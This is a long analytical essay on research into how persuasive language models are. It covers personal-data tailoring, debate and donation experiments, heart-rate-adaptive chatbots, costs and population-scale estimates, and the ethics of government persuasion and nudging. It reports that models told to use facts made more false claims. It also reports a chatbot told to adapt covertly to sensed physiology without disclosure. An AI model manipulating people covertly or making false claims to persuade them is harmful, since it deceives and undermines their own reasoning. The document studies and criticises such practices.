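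People who debated GPT-4 when it had facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without such facts. The two groups differed in both opponent and tailoring, so the figure can't be attributed to tailoring alone.

It also describes odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of people who debate a human finish on the human's side. Their odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a chance of 44%. If the chance itself had risen by 81.2%, it would be 54%. The other results convert in the same way:

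| Opponent | Odds compared with a human who lacks the facts | What a 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the facts | 15.7% lower, not significant | 27% |
| GPT-4 without the facts | 21.9% higher, not significant | 34% |
| GPT-4 with the facts | 81.2% higher | 44% |

Tailoring accounts for the step from 34% to 44%. The original article reported this step as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues give the correct value as 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They estimate that tailoring raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. In the example, the data are compatible with anything from no gain to a rise from 34% to 54%. Salvi and colleagues accept that this comparison alone can't establish that tailoring helped GPT-4.

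The debates are also an odd model for a government message, because participants argued a side that the researchers had assigned, which a parent reading a leaflet doesn't do. In every condition except tailored GPT-4, people tended to move towards their assigned side, so a good opponent had to stop them from persuading themselves.

Later papers have often described the result as if it measured tailoring. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, gives the increase as 82%, close to the 81.7% in the debate study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). The survey notes that GPT-4 without the facts did not significantly beat humans, and infers that "personalization was crucial". This doesn't follow, because one result can be statistically significant and another not, without a reliable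 difference between them.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes the figure as an 81.2% increase in the "probability of persuasion with personalization" and uses it to decide how many people to recruit. In the paper's own experiment, with 835 participants, GPT-4's tailored texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The experiment didn't include untailored GPT-4 texts, so it can't isolate the effect of tailoring, but the result would be surprising if tailoring nearly doubled the chance of persuading someone.

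*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). This result doesn't show whether tailoring makes AI messages more persuasive, because the meta-analysis didn't compare tailored messages with generic ones, and only one of the seven studies, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, used tailoring.

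### Donations and heart rates

Two experiments from 2026 go beyond measuring stated opinions and tailoring messages to questionnaire answers. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave Americans a ten-cent bonus that they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post written by either GPT-4.5 or a person. The post was tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, tailored to a very different reader, or generic.

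In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, against 11.1% for generic posts. The gain was statistically significant but amounted to about a quarter of a cent, and these averages combine human and AI posts. The GPT-4.5 posts were the same in both experiments, so the change may have come from the new human writers, who were now writing for people like themselves, from different participants, or from chance. Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's generic and tailored posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7.

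*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested tailoring based on much more intimate data. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received readings of their heart rate and pupil size after each reply, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the readings.

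Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. The results are striking, but the sample is tiny, and the researchers introduced the heart-rate readings and the extra instructions together. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions, so people may have been responding to its more assertive manner. A version with the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate would have helped separate these explanations.

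After the researchers disclosed the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but they found no clear evidence that the sensing moved opinions less. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or boredom may also have affected the results. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that telling people about the data protects them from the data's influence.

### Why do the results disagree?

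Some of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are side by side:

| Experiment | What the model knew | Tailored version compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, iPhone adverts | Personality | An advert for the opposite trait | People preferred the match on three of four traits |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine personal facts | Generic message | 1.4 points lower, not significant |
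| Argyle and colleagues | Traits and beliefs | Generic message | No clear difference |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal facts | GPT-4 without the facts | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic post | No gain, then 2.6% more of the bonus |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Chatbot without readings or instructions | 1.42 points higher rating |

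Tailoring appears most effective when tailored messages are compared with messages meant for a different kind of person. Hackenburg and Margetts found that these mismatched messages can be less persuasive than generic ones, as did Caffier and colleagues. Tailoring can therefore backfire when a government's records contain errors. If the ministry's software wrongly groups a mother who fears side effects with parents who distrust the state, her message may persuade her less than the leaflet everyone used to receive.

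A good generic message is hard to improve by tailoring because people mostly respond to the same arguments. Evidence that persuades a young left-wing voter to support NATO will often persuade an older conservative too, if less strongly. When GPT-4 has only 200 words, material about the reader's occupation or religion may displace a better argument that would have persuaded nearly anyone.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the evidence, reasonably objects that a writer with information about the reader can do everything an uninformed writer can, and more. It argues that the better question is which kind of tailoring works and by how much. This holds for an ideal writer, who would ignore the information when it didn't help, but the models in these experiments had instructions to use it. The survey also describes a study in which tailoring alone could do worse than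 a simple baseline but became highly effective when it guided how the model presented statistics.

Basic facts about people are also poor evidence of their reasons, as with the parents in the measles example. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or treat all the Democrats in a sample as one typical Democrat and write something that feels like a stereotype. This is plausible because simulated audiences have done poorly at telling individuals apart.

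Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the iPhone adverts, argued that tailoring messages to simple demographics was bound to disappoint and that using rich psychological profiles would work better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political views, and that campaigns have this information but rarely have personality scores. They also note that they measured changes in attitude, unlike several of the studies that found better results for tailoring. They agree that other data or methods might work, and conclude only that tailoring with current models is not guaranteed to help.

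The models may simply have made poor use of the personal information they had. When Argyle and colleagues reduced each of GPT-4's texts to a one-sentence summary, the core arguments were much the same whether or not the text was tailored. The information seems to have changed the presentation more than the reasons. A good nurse adapts the reasons, talking to one parent about side effects and another about opening hours. An experiment that first asked people what was stopping them might therefore find a larger benefit, though it would test the effect of responding to their answers as much as the effect of having a profile.

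This may also be why debates differ from single messages. In a conversation, even a model with no personal data soon learns what the other person thinks from their replies. The "untailored" GPT-4 in the debates could answer each participant's actual objections, which a leaflet can't do. Having personal data beforehand might then add little, or it might help the model choose a better opening. Salvi and colleagues found no measurable difference in writing style between the tailored and untailored debates, and suspect that GPT-4 used the data to choose which issues to raise. But conversation alone isn't reliably more persuasive than a single message, as the immigration and education experiments showed.

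### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments gave a model anything like a government's records. A state may know when someone lost a job, which letters she ignored last year, whether she eventually complied, and what she asked a benefits chatbot. Such records include behaviour as well as descriptions, so they could show which messages have already worked on her. They could also be wrong or out of date, and the penalty for mismatched messages suggests that such errors would matter.

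The experiments were also brief. Participants in the work by Argyle and colleagues met the persuader once, for a few seconds to a few minutes. A ministry can write every month for years, learn from each reply and earn a parent's trust. Repetition might make tailoring far more effective, or parents might notice the pattern and stop reading. Hölbling and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time, because nobody can tell from a single session whether an effect grows or fades.

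Most of the models are also old now. GPT-4 wrote the messages for Hackenburg and Margetts in July 2023, and they warned that their result might be a lower bound. A stronger model could be better at choosing which facts to use. But it would probably also write better generic messages, so the gap between tailored and generic messages might not grow.

The averages have two limits that matter a great deal to the measles campaign. They don't measure practical tailoring, such as bus times and translations, which can help people who don't need persuading. They can also hide harm to a few people. A message that exploits grief might strongly affect someone whose husband has just died but not most other readers, so an experiment on several thousand volunteers could easily report no effect. A finding that tailoring adds little on average therefore offers little reassurance about a system that targets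 people at their worst moments.

To find out more, a ministry could randomly assign parents to receive either reminders that draw on its full records or a good generic reminder for a year, then compare vaccination rates and complaints. But it would have to build the profiling system before it knew whether the system worked. Hackenburg and Margetts faced a small version of this problem with their own software, and decided to share the code only case by case because someone might misuse it.

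## How much could AI persuasion shift a whole population?

Even without personal data, a model can change people's opinions in a few minutes of conversation, and the newest models researchers have tested do it better than campaign adverts. How far this could shift opinion across a whole country depends on what makes a model persuasive and how many people would ever talk to it. Researchers can measure the first fairly well in experiments, but they learn little about the second because they pay people to take part.

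### What makes a model persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of AI persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, then compared the adults' opinions with those of a control group. The preprint reported 76,977 participants, a figure several news reports repeated, but the published version reports 42,357.

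The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, even though their experiments should have been able to detect gaps as large as these, which were about three points or more. The disagreement probably comes from differences in the models or their instructions.

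Hackenburg and colleagues then measured how much each of several changes added to a model's effect on opinion:

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| The same software, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
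| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The top three rows are forms of post-training, the further training and adjustment a model gets after learning from a huge body of text. The best method used a second model, trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model chose one. This increased a small open model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. A government or campaign group could therefore build a persuasive model without access to the largest models, and without the safeguards their developers add.

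Prompting (the instructions a model gets before the conversation) raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that human campaigners value, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

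*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an experiment with 24 models and 25,982 Americans, found that larger models were more persuasive, but that the gains shrank as models grew.

Personal information helped least. It added less than a point under every method, even when the model saw the person's written explanation of their view.

### Facts, including false ones

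The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to increase the number of factual claims they made. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight sets of instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with so few sets to compare, the true figure could be almost anything above zero.

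Newer models don't all follow this pattern. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le gave several of them the same instructions to use facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20 points to 11. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers changed opinions no more than others did. Opinions changed more in conversations where the model suggested an action, such as signing a petition, but perhaps only because models suggest action to people who already seem to agree.

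Conversations with more claims also contained more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation of a few minutes contained about 22 claims, of which six or seven (30%) were false or mostly false.

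The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot that has to give many facts will eventually run out of good ones. A ministry that allowed only checked claims might therefore lose little persuasive power, though its chatbot would have fewer claims to make.

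Specialists disagree about whether this is good news. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the political scientist Ethan Porter welcomes the evidence that people accept facts that conflict with their beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies is also encouraged that evidence persuades people more than group loyalty does, but points out that people are also persuaded by false claims presented as facts. A parent who changes her mind because of an invented statistic is still reasoning sensibly from what she was told.

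### Candidates and campaign adverts

Rand and other colleagues also tested whether chatbots could change how people feel about candidates, in experiments published in *Nature*. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The model was instructed to be polite and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

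Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes this as roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested in the two previous elections. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) also gives almost four points for Trump supporters, but Science News gives 2.3 points for Trump supporters and reports the larger shift among Harris supporters.

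The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, where 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part in similar experiments before the 2025 elections. Those who talked to a model arguing for the candidate they liked less moved about ten points. The largest shift was among about 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American. Voters had presumably thought much less about the measure than about Trump.

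If everyone warms to a candidate by four points on this scale, the average moves by four points, but perhaps nobody votes differently. A four-point shift therefore does not mean that 4% of people changed their vote. Few participants changed how they planned to vote. The effects were weaker a month later but still measurable.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) directly compared chatbots with persuasive videos in two experiments with 10,417 Americans. Talking to a Claude model from 2024 or early 2025 was about as effective as watching a video. The chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it pretended to be human, so a government would have gained nothing by lying about that.

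In a 2026 study of 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le found that newer models were clearly more persuasive than campaign adverts. On whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, an advert raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advert. The second comparison is weaker because the advert failed to play, so the researchers used a result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants.

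Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, but even Grok was more persuasive than the adverts. The chatbots had more time, since a typical conversation included more than 600 words from the model and the adverts lasted a minute at most. The researchers also measured opinions only immediately afterwards. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and more capable models may well be more persuasive.

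### The price of a changed mind

People have to see a message before it can persuade them, and Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of reaching them. They estimated that changing one voter's opinion costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. The published version puts the chatbot's range at $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

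In the survey, both methods raised support for the lower college fees by about 13 points at first, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The researchers used the 5-point figure and assumed that adverts would have only 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points, because people normally ignore them. At five cents per viewing, each changed opinion would cost $100.

For chatbots, they bought adverts on Meta that invited people to talk to one. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If 5 in 100 conversations have a lasting effect, each lasting change of opinion costs $74. Offering people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, reduced it to $48.

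The comparison depends heavily on the 1% figure. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive in the real world, and used the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would reduce the cost of the adverts to about $7. For chatbots they assumed no loss, although people recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific. If the conversations worked half as well outside the survey, each changed opinion would cost about $100 to $150. The figures therefore don't show that chatbots are cheaper, and someone who changes their mind about college fees won't necessarily change their vote.

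Finding enough people to talk to was harder than paying for the conversations. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering a dollar, 73 (less than 1%) said at least two things to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the advert to 130 million Americans would change about 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users, so paying them all to talk would change about 5,500 votes.

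### From an experiment to ten million adults

Suppose a government uses a chatbot to try to change opinion in a country of 10 million adults. The chatbot reaches 20% of them, or 2 million people, and 30% of those, or 600,000, finish the conversation. If 3% of the people who finish change their view, that is 18,000 people, and if a third of those changes last, 6,000 people still hold their new view.

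These figures are only illustrative. Three in 100 is well below the experimental results because people outside an experiment have less reason to pay attention. An academic quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the British participants were paid and briefed, unlike the audience of a real campaign. A third is a reasonable guess for how much of the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, and in the American experiment 5 of the 13 points (38%) remained.

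The result depends heavily on each figure:

| Assumption changed | People who change their view | Still changed later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| 2% reached | 1,800 | 600 |
| 80% reached | 72,000 | 24,000 |
| 1% finish | 600 | 200 |
| 60% finish | 36,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 100 change their view | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 15 in 100 change their view | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| A tenth of the change lasts | 18,000 | 1,800 |
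| Two thirds of the change lasts | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| All four low figures | 20 | 2 |
| All four high figures | 720,000 | 480,000 |

The last two rows are extreme, partly because the assumptions aren't independent. People who choose to finish a conversation with a government chatbot may already be sympathetic, so a campaign that gets more people to finish might persuade a smaller share of them. The calculation also leaves out opponents, who can run their own chatbots.

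Three in 100 is also a net figure. Five people might move towards the government's view while two move away, and those two may be the ones who felt pressured.

Whether 6,000 people matter depends on what the government wants from them. They are 0.06% of the adults, enough to decide only a very close national vote. But a parent who changes her mind about the measles vaccine needs to stay persuaded only until the appointment, so the relevant figure for a vaccination campaign is the larger one, 18,000. Some of those parents still won't go, particularly if the clinic is two hours away.

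### How many people would ever see it?

Messages differ much more in how many people see and finish them than in how persuasive they are. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A weak message that reaches a whole population can therefore change more minds than a highly persuasive one that few people see.

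Many hidden campaigns achieve little because they start without an audience. An invented journalist has no readers at first, however well a model writes her articles, and most of the content that Anthropic traced to state-linked users of Claude drew little or no genuine engagement. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that this will continue, because most people will still read little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce.

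That is much less reassuring when a government is speaking to its own citizens. A health ministry has the address of every child on the vaccination register, and a tax office can write to nearly every adult. People open these letters because ignoring them can cost money. They also finish conversations with a service chatbot to get a licence or a payment.

Suppose that 60% of the 10 million adults use such a chatbot in a year and 90% of them finish. If the chatbot slips in an argument for some government policy and is no more persuasive than before, 162,000 people change their view and 54,000 of them keep the new view. That is nine times the original result, although the model and its words are unchanged.

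The persuasion would also be harder to notice than in any of the experiments. Jacob Teeny, who studies the psychology of persuasion, suggested to Science News that a chatbot could steer someone towards politics while answering a question about dinner. Someone renewing a driving licence doesn't expect an argument about immigration, and can't easily leave before the renewal is done. A company that runs a popular assistant has a similar advantage, as does anyone who gains control of the assistant.

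Distrust limits this power to some extent. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested ChatGPT in short conversations about economic misconceptions and found that it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A government chatbot would probably meet the same resistance from the government's opponents. A government that is honest about running the chatbot has to accept this resistance, which gives dishonest governments a reason to hide their role.

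### Does a small effect excuse the attempt?

An official might defend a manipulative campaign by saying it hardly works. Of the 600,000 people who finish the conversation, 582,000 keep their opinions, and most of the other 18,000 change back within weeks.

But the official would not pay for the messages without expecting them to influence somebody. The people they do influence are no better off just because most others were unaffected.

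A small effect also weakens the usual excuse for manipulation, that it does good. Suppose a ministry's guilt-inducing chatbot persuades 18,000 parents to vaccinate and an honest one would have persuaded 17,000. The ministry has put pressure on 600,000 parents to gain 1,000 extra vaccinations, which it might have gained by running a few more buses to clinics. Even 1,000 would be a substantial benefit in a serious outbreak, so the argument doesn't rule out manipulation in every emergency. But officials should compare the manipulative message with the best honest one, whereas most of these experiments compare a persuasive message with none.

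Some of the harm doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind. If the ministry's chatbot made false claims as often as the most persuasive versions in the British study, 600,000 conversations would contain nearly 4 million false claims. If the 2 million people who saw the campaign all learned later that it was deceptive, many might trust the ministry less, including those who had ignored the campaign at the time.

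The size of the effect does matter for other decisions. A country with limited money for oversight should worry more about a chatbot that millions of people must use than about a thousand fake accounts with no followers, and it can reasonably punish a failed campaign less than one that changed an election. Officials deciding whether to run a campaign, however, have to choose before they know how many people it will affect.

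## When may a government try to change what people think or do?

An official with a truthful, well-tested message still has to ask whether the government should send it. A health ministry can hire the same agency, buy the same adverts and use the same language model as a soft-drinks company, but its position differs in four ways.

Because a government can compel people, even its friendly advice carries some pressure. A parent who ignores a ministry's letter may wonder whether a fine or a social worker comes next, a worry that doesn't arise when someone ignores an advert for lemonade. Fox (2016), in *The Limits of Democratic Persuasion*, adds that officials speak with presumed authority and can repeat a message through schools, statues, stamps and public holidays until people can hardly avoid it.

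A government also holds records that people had to give it, such as tax returns. A customer who dislikes what a shop does with her data can go to another shop, but she can't choose a different tax office.

Unlike a company, a government also claims to speak for the people it addresses. A ministry that treats a neighbourhood as a source of crime therefore insults the residents in their own name and with their own taxes.

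Finally, a government answers to public opinion. If it changes what citizens think, it may also change how they judge its record.

### Can a government shape the opinion that judges it?

In November 2015 the party Alternative for Germany (AfD) planned a demonstration in Berlin under the slogan "Red Card for Merkel". The education minister, Johanna Wanka, replied on her ministry's website that the AfD deserved the red card instead. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 27 February 2018* found that she had violated the party's right to compete on equal terms. The judges feared that a government could use its authority and resources to reverse the way a democracy forms its political will, which should pass from the people to the state.

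The case was about fairness between parties, but the same fear applies to anything a government does to its citizens' opinions. It can be set out as an argument:

1. A government has a right to rule only if its citizens can judge it and replace it.
2. Their judgement gives it that right only if they reach it for themselves.
3. People do not reach an opinion for themselves if the government manipulates them into it.
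4. Government messages affect the opinions by which citizens judge the government.
5. Nobody else reliably corrects the effect.
6. Therefore, a government that manipulates its citizens weakens its own right to rule.

Some people would reject the first premise because they think a government earns its right to rule by results, such as healthy children. Citizens would still need an honest account of those results, and a government that manipulates opinion about its record denies them one.

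Everyone picks up opinions from parents, friends and newspapers, so the second premise can't require citizens to form their opinions without any influence. The German judges offer a more workable standard, that voters must be able to form their opinions in a free and open process. Ministers can take part in that process as long as people can weigh what they say and hear the other side.

On the third premise, *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) quotes Assaf Sharon's claim that the judgements of a manipulated public "express no independent will". That is too strong for many cases. Gorin's imaginary voters reasoned well about the policies that candidate Green showed them, and most people who receive a manipulative message don't change their minds. Manipulation therefore damages a government's mandate to different degrees. A government that manipulated 18,000 voters would have won anyway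 if its margin was half a million, but nobody can be sure of that if its margin was 10,000.

The fourth premise is false for many messages. A parent who learns when a clinic opens may think better of the government, but only because it runs a useful service. The German judges accept that governing well or badly affects elections, and object only when a government deliberately intervenes in them. The premise is true of messages about the government's record, its disputed policies and its critics, and can be true of apparently harmless advice. Suppose a ministry closes half its clinics and then sends parents a year of messages about their personal responsibility to vaccinate. Each message may be sound, but together they lead parents to blame themselves for the effects of the ministry's decision.

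Whether anyone corrects the effect depends on the country. The AfD could go to court, and the court made Wanka take down her statement, but only on the day of the demonstration, when most people had presumably decided whether to attend. The final ruling took more than two years. In other countries there may be nobody to complain to. Perry World House's *Mastering the Paradox* cites a finding that 84% of 601 state-managed media organisations in 170 countries lack editorial independence, though the figure excludes private media. *Disinformation under the guise of democracy* describes how Viktor Orbán's governments in Hungary built a propaganda machine from 2010 while dismantling the legal and social controls that might have restrained it.

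A government can also block correction without censoring anyone. Talgatova (2026) describes regimes that bury awkward stories under emotional, distracting or friendly material instead of deleting them. Language models make such material very easy to produce. Private messages cause a different problem, because critics don't see them and so can't respond.

The argument therefore works best against manipulation about the government itself, in places where few people can reply. It gives no reason to object to honest persuasion, which citizens can weigh and reject.

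### The case for state persuasion

Governments often know things that people urgently need to know, for example that a town's water is contaminated or that measles has reached a nursery. If officials said nothing for fear of influencing anyone, people would get ill.

Governments have reason to speak because voters need to understand their policies to hold them accountable. The German Federal Government's *Right to information* justifies official communication by arguing that democratic decisions require informed citizens. The German judges likewise allow ministers to explain what they have done and plan to do, issue warnings and recommendations, and correct false claims. They reject a "right to counter-attack", under which a minister could respond to abuse or falsehoods in kind.

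In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?*, Brettschneider (2010) argues that a democracy must also defend its own values. Some liberals want the state to protect hate groups' speech and stay neutral, while others want it to ban that speech. To resolve this disagreement, Brettschneider separates the state's power to coerce from its power to express views. He thinks the state should protect the Ku Klux Klan's right to speak and also publicly condemn what the Klan says.

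Brettschneider argues that free speech rests on a value the Klan rejects, the equality of citizens. Citizens have the right to hear and make any political argument because they are free and equal, and they cannot freely accept equality unless they may also reject it. But if the state protects racist speech and says nothing about it, people may mistake the protection for approval. He concludes that the state has a duty to explain why the right exists and to try to win people over, which he calls "democratic persuasion". Judges do this when they give reasons for protecting speech they find hateful. Fox's examples include Martin Luther King Day and Ireland's formal apology in 2013 to the women confined in the Magdalene Laundries.

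Brettschneider sets two limits on democratic persuasion. The state may not use methods that violate basic rights, such as threatening to punish people for their opinions. It also may target only beliefs that are openly hostile to equal citizenship or can't plausibly be reconciled with it, not every belief that is unkind or favors inequality. A citizen who opposes affirmative action, for instance, may understand equality differently, so the state should not condemn her.

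Under these limits, the theory would support a ministry that argued against excluding a minority's children from clinics, but not one that promoted a tax cut. Brettschneider thinks public health warnings may be permissible for other reasons, which he doesn't explore.

Brettschneider also counts spending as one of the ways a state may express its views. Billingham (2019), in *State Speech as a Response to Hate Speech*, describes this as refusing to fund or subsidise groups that reject equal citizenship. Brettschneider defines coercion as threatening a punishment in order to prohibit something, so he can say that a group denied a grant remains free to speak. But a charity that would have to close without the money might see little difference between losing it and being coerced.

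Fox mainly objects that Brettschneider allows too many ways of persuading people. Brettschneider excludes subliminal methods and propaganda that replaces reasons with mockery or character assassination. But he permits emotional appeals and rhetoric, and says that, other things being equal, the state should prefer whatever convinces more people.

Fox thinks this threatens people's autonomy, because people should form their moral identities in response to reasons, and a state that changes them by other means denies them that chance. He also doubts that the state has the authority to do it. On Joseph Raz's account, a state may direct people when its orders help them act on reasons they already have, as with climate change, which nobody can solve alone. This account could justify telling people what to do, but not shaping what they care about.

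Fox adds that values people adopt without reasons are fragile, because nothing sustains them once the effect of the rhetoric fades. This argument is less convincing, since people keep childhood loyalties to a religion or a football team for decades without having reasoned their way into them.

He would fix this by adding a third limit, under which the state may use emotion only to make people aware of considerations they might otherwise have missed. The film about the boy who died of measles could meet this limit, but the guilt-inducing text about Lena would not, because her mother already knew everything in it.

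### Nudges and the power behind them

Governments also change behaviour without making an argument. Andrić and Kasirzadeh retell the story of Frederick the Great, who wanted eighteenth-century Prussians to eat potatoes to avoid famine. He praised the unpopular crop in public and posted guards around the royal potato fields, which made people curious about what was worth guarding.

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension and let them opt out. Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, a government unit set up in 2010, put lines such as "most people pay their tax on time" into tax letters.

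Thaler and Sunstein call their approach "libertarian paternalism". It is paternalist because it tries to make people better off, and libertarian because people can easily refuse. They say nudges should make people better off by their own standards, not those of officials.

Noggle describes several objections to nudges. Mark White asks how officials can know what each person's interests are. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen answer that nudges are weak, so someone with different preferences will resist, although people may not resist an influence they haven't noticed. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges on the grounds that something always influences our choices. Noggle replies that being jostled on a crowded train doesn't give another passenger permission to push you where he wants you to go. He also worries that a life full of nudges might change people's preferences even if no single nudge did.

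The autonomy objection is more basic. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch compare a law that makes drivers wear seat belts with an imaginary subliminal message that makes people brush their teeth. The law removes an option, but drivers know this and can still think what they like about it. The message leaves every option open but interferes with how people decide. If that is right, an open command can respect people more than a hidden influence that never limits their choices. Till Grüne-Yanoff adds that the mere power to steer people in this way makes them less free, because they can't defend themselves against it.

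In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) takes up this last complaint, starting from the republican idea that people are unfree if someone has power over their lives that they don't control, even if that person never uses it. He calls such power "alien control", and others call it domination. Showing that nudges are gentle and good for people doesn't answer the complaint, because people under a kind master are still unfree. But interference doesn't dominate people who control it. Someone who gives her partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on the understanding that she can have it back at a day's notice, remains free when he refuses to open the cupboard.

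Schmidt argues that nudges can work in the open, while his opponents say that they work only when hidden and that citizens therefore can't control them. He cites a study by George Loewenstein and colleagues, who told people about a default in a form recording their wishes for future medical care and found that the default still worked. If openness does weaken a nudge, Schmidt thinks a government should accept the weaker effect.

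He requires only that a "watchful person" could spot each nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort, not that everyone notice it. Most shoppers don't know how farm subsidies affect the price of their vegetables, for example, but they can find out. Democratic control also requires elections, courts, regulators, and pressure groups with the expertise to challenge officials before and after a policy starts.

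He even concludes that people who fear domination should often want more public nudging. Companies already nudge customers towards debt, bad food and weak privacy settings, and customers have no vote on this. A government could require better default settings or add warning labels, and voters could remove the government if they disliked the result.

*The power to nudge* (Schmidt, 2018) describes how the upper house of the Dutch parliament voted, by 38 to 36, to make everyone an organ donor unless they opted out. The policy was public and contested before it affected anyone. But governments can also avoid such votes. The New Republic argues that nudging suited Barack Obama partly because it didn't need approval from a hostile Congress. His 2015 order telling agencies to use behavioural science was public, but legislators had not voted for it.

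Schmidt's defence of pension defaults is good, but it applies less well to AI-tailored persuasion. Everyone in a pension scheme gets the same default, so one watchful employee can warn the rest, whereas a parent who talks to a ministry's chatbot sees only her own conversation. Schmidt also admits that people may find framing harder to spot, and tailored messages rely heavily on framing.

Democratic control also depends on citizens' opinions. A pension default doesn't change most of those opinions, but a campaign for the government's immigration policy tries to change the opinions of the same voters who are supposed to control the campaign. Their approval is then weaker evidence that the government used its power properly.

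Schmidt also sets aside whether contested nudges are manipulative and asks only whether people control them. A majority might openly vote for texts that shame parents whose children have missed a vaccine. The texts could meet his conditions and still give those parents good reason to complain.

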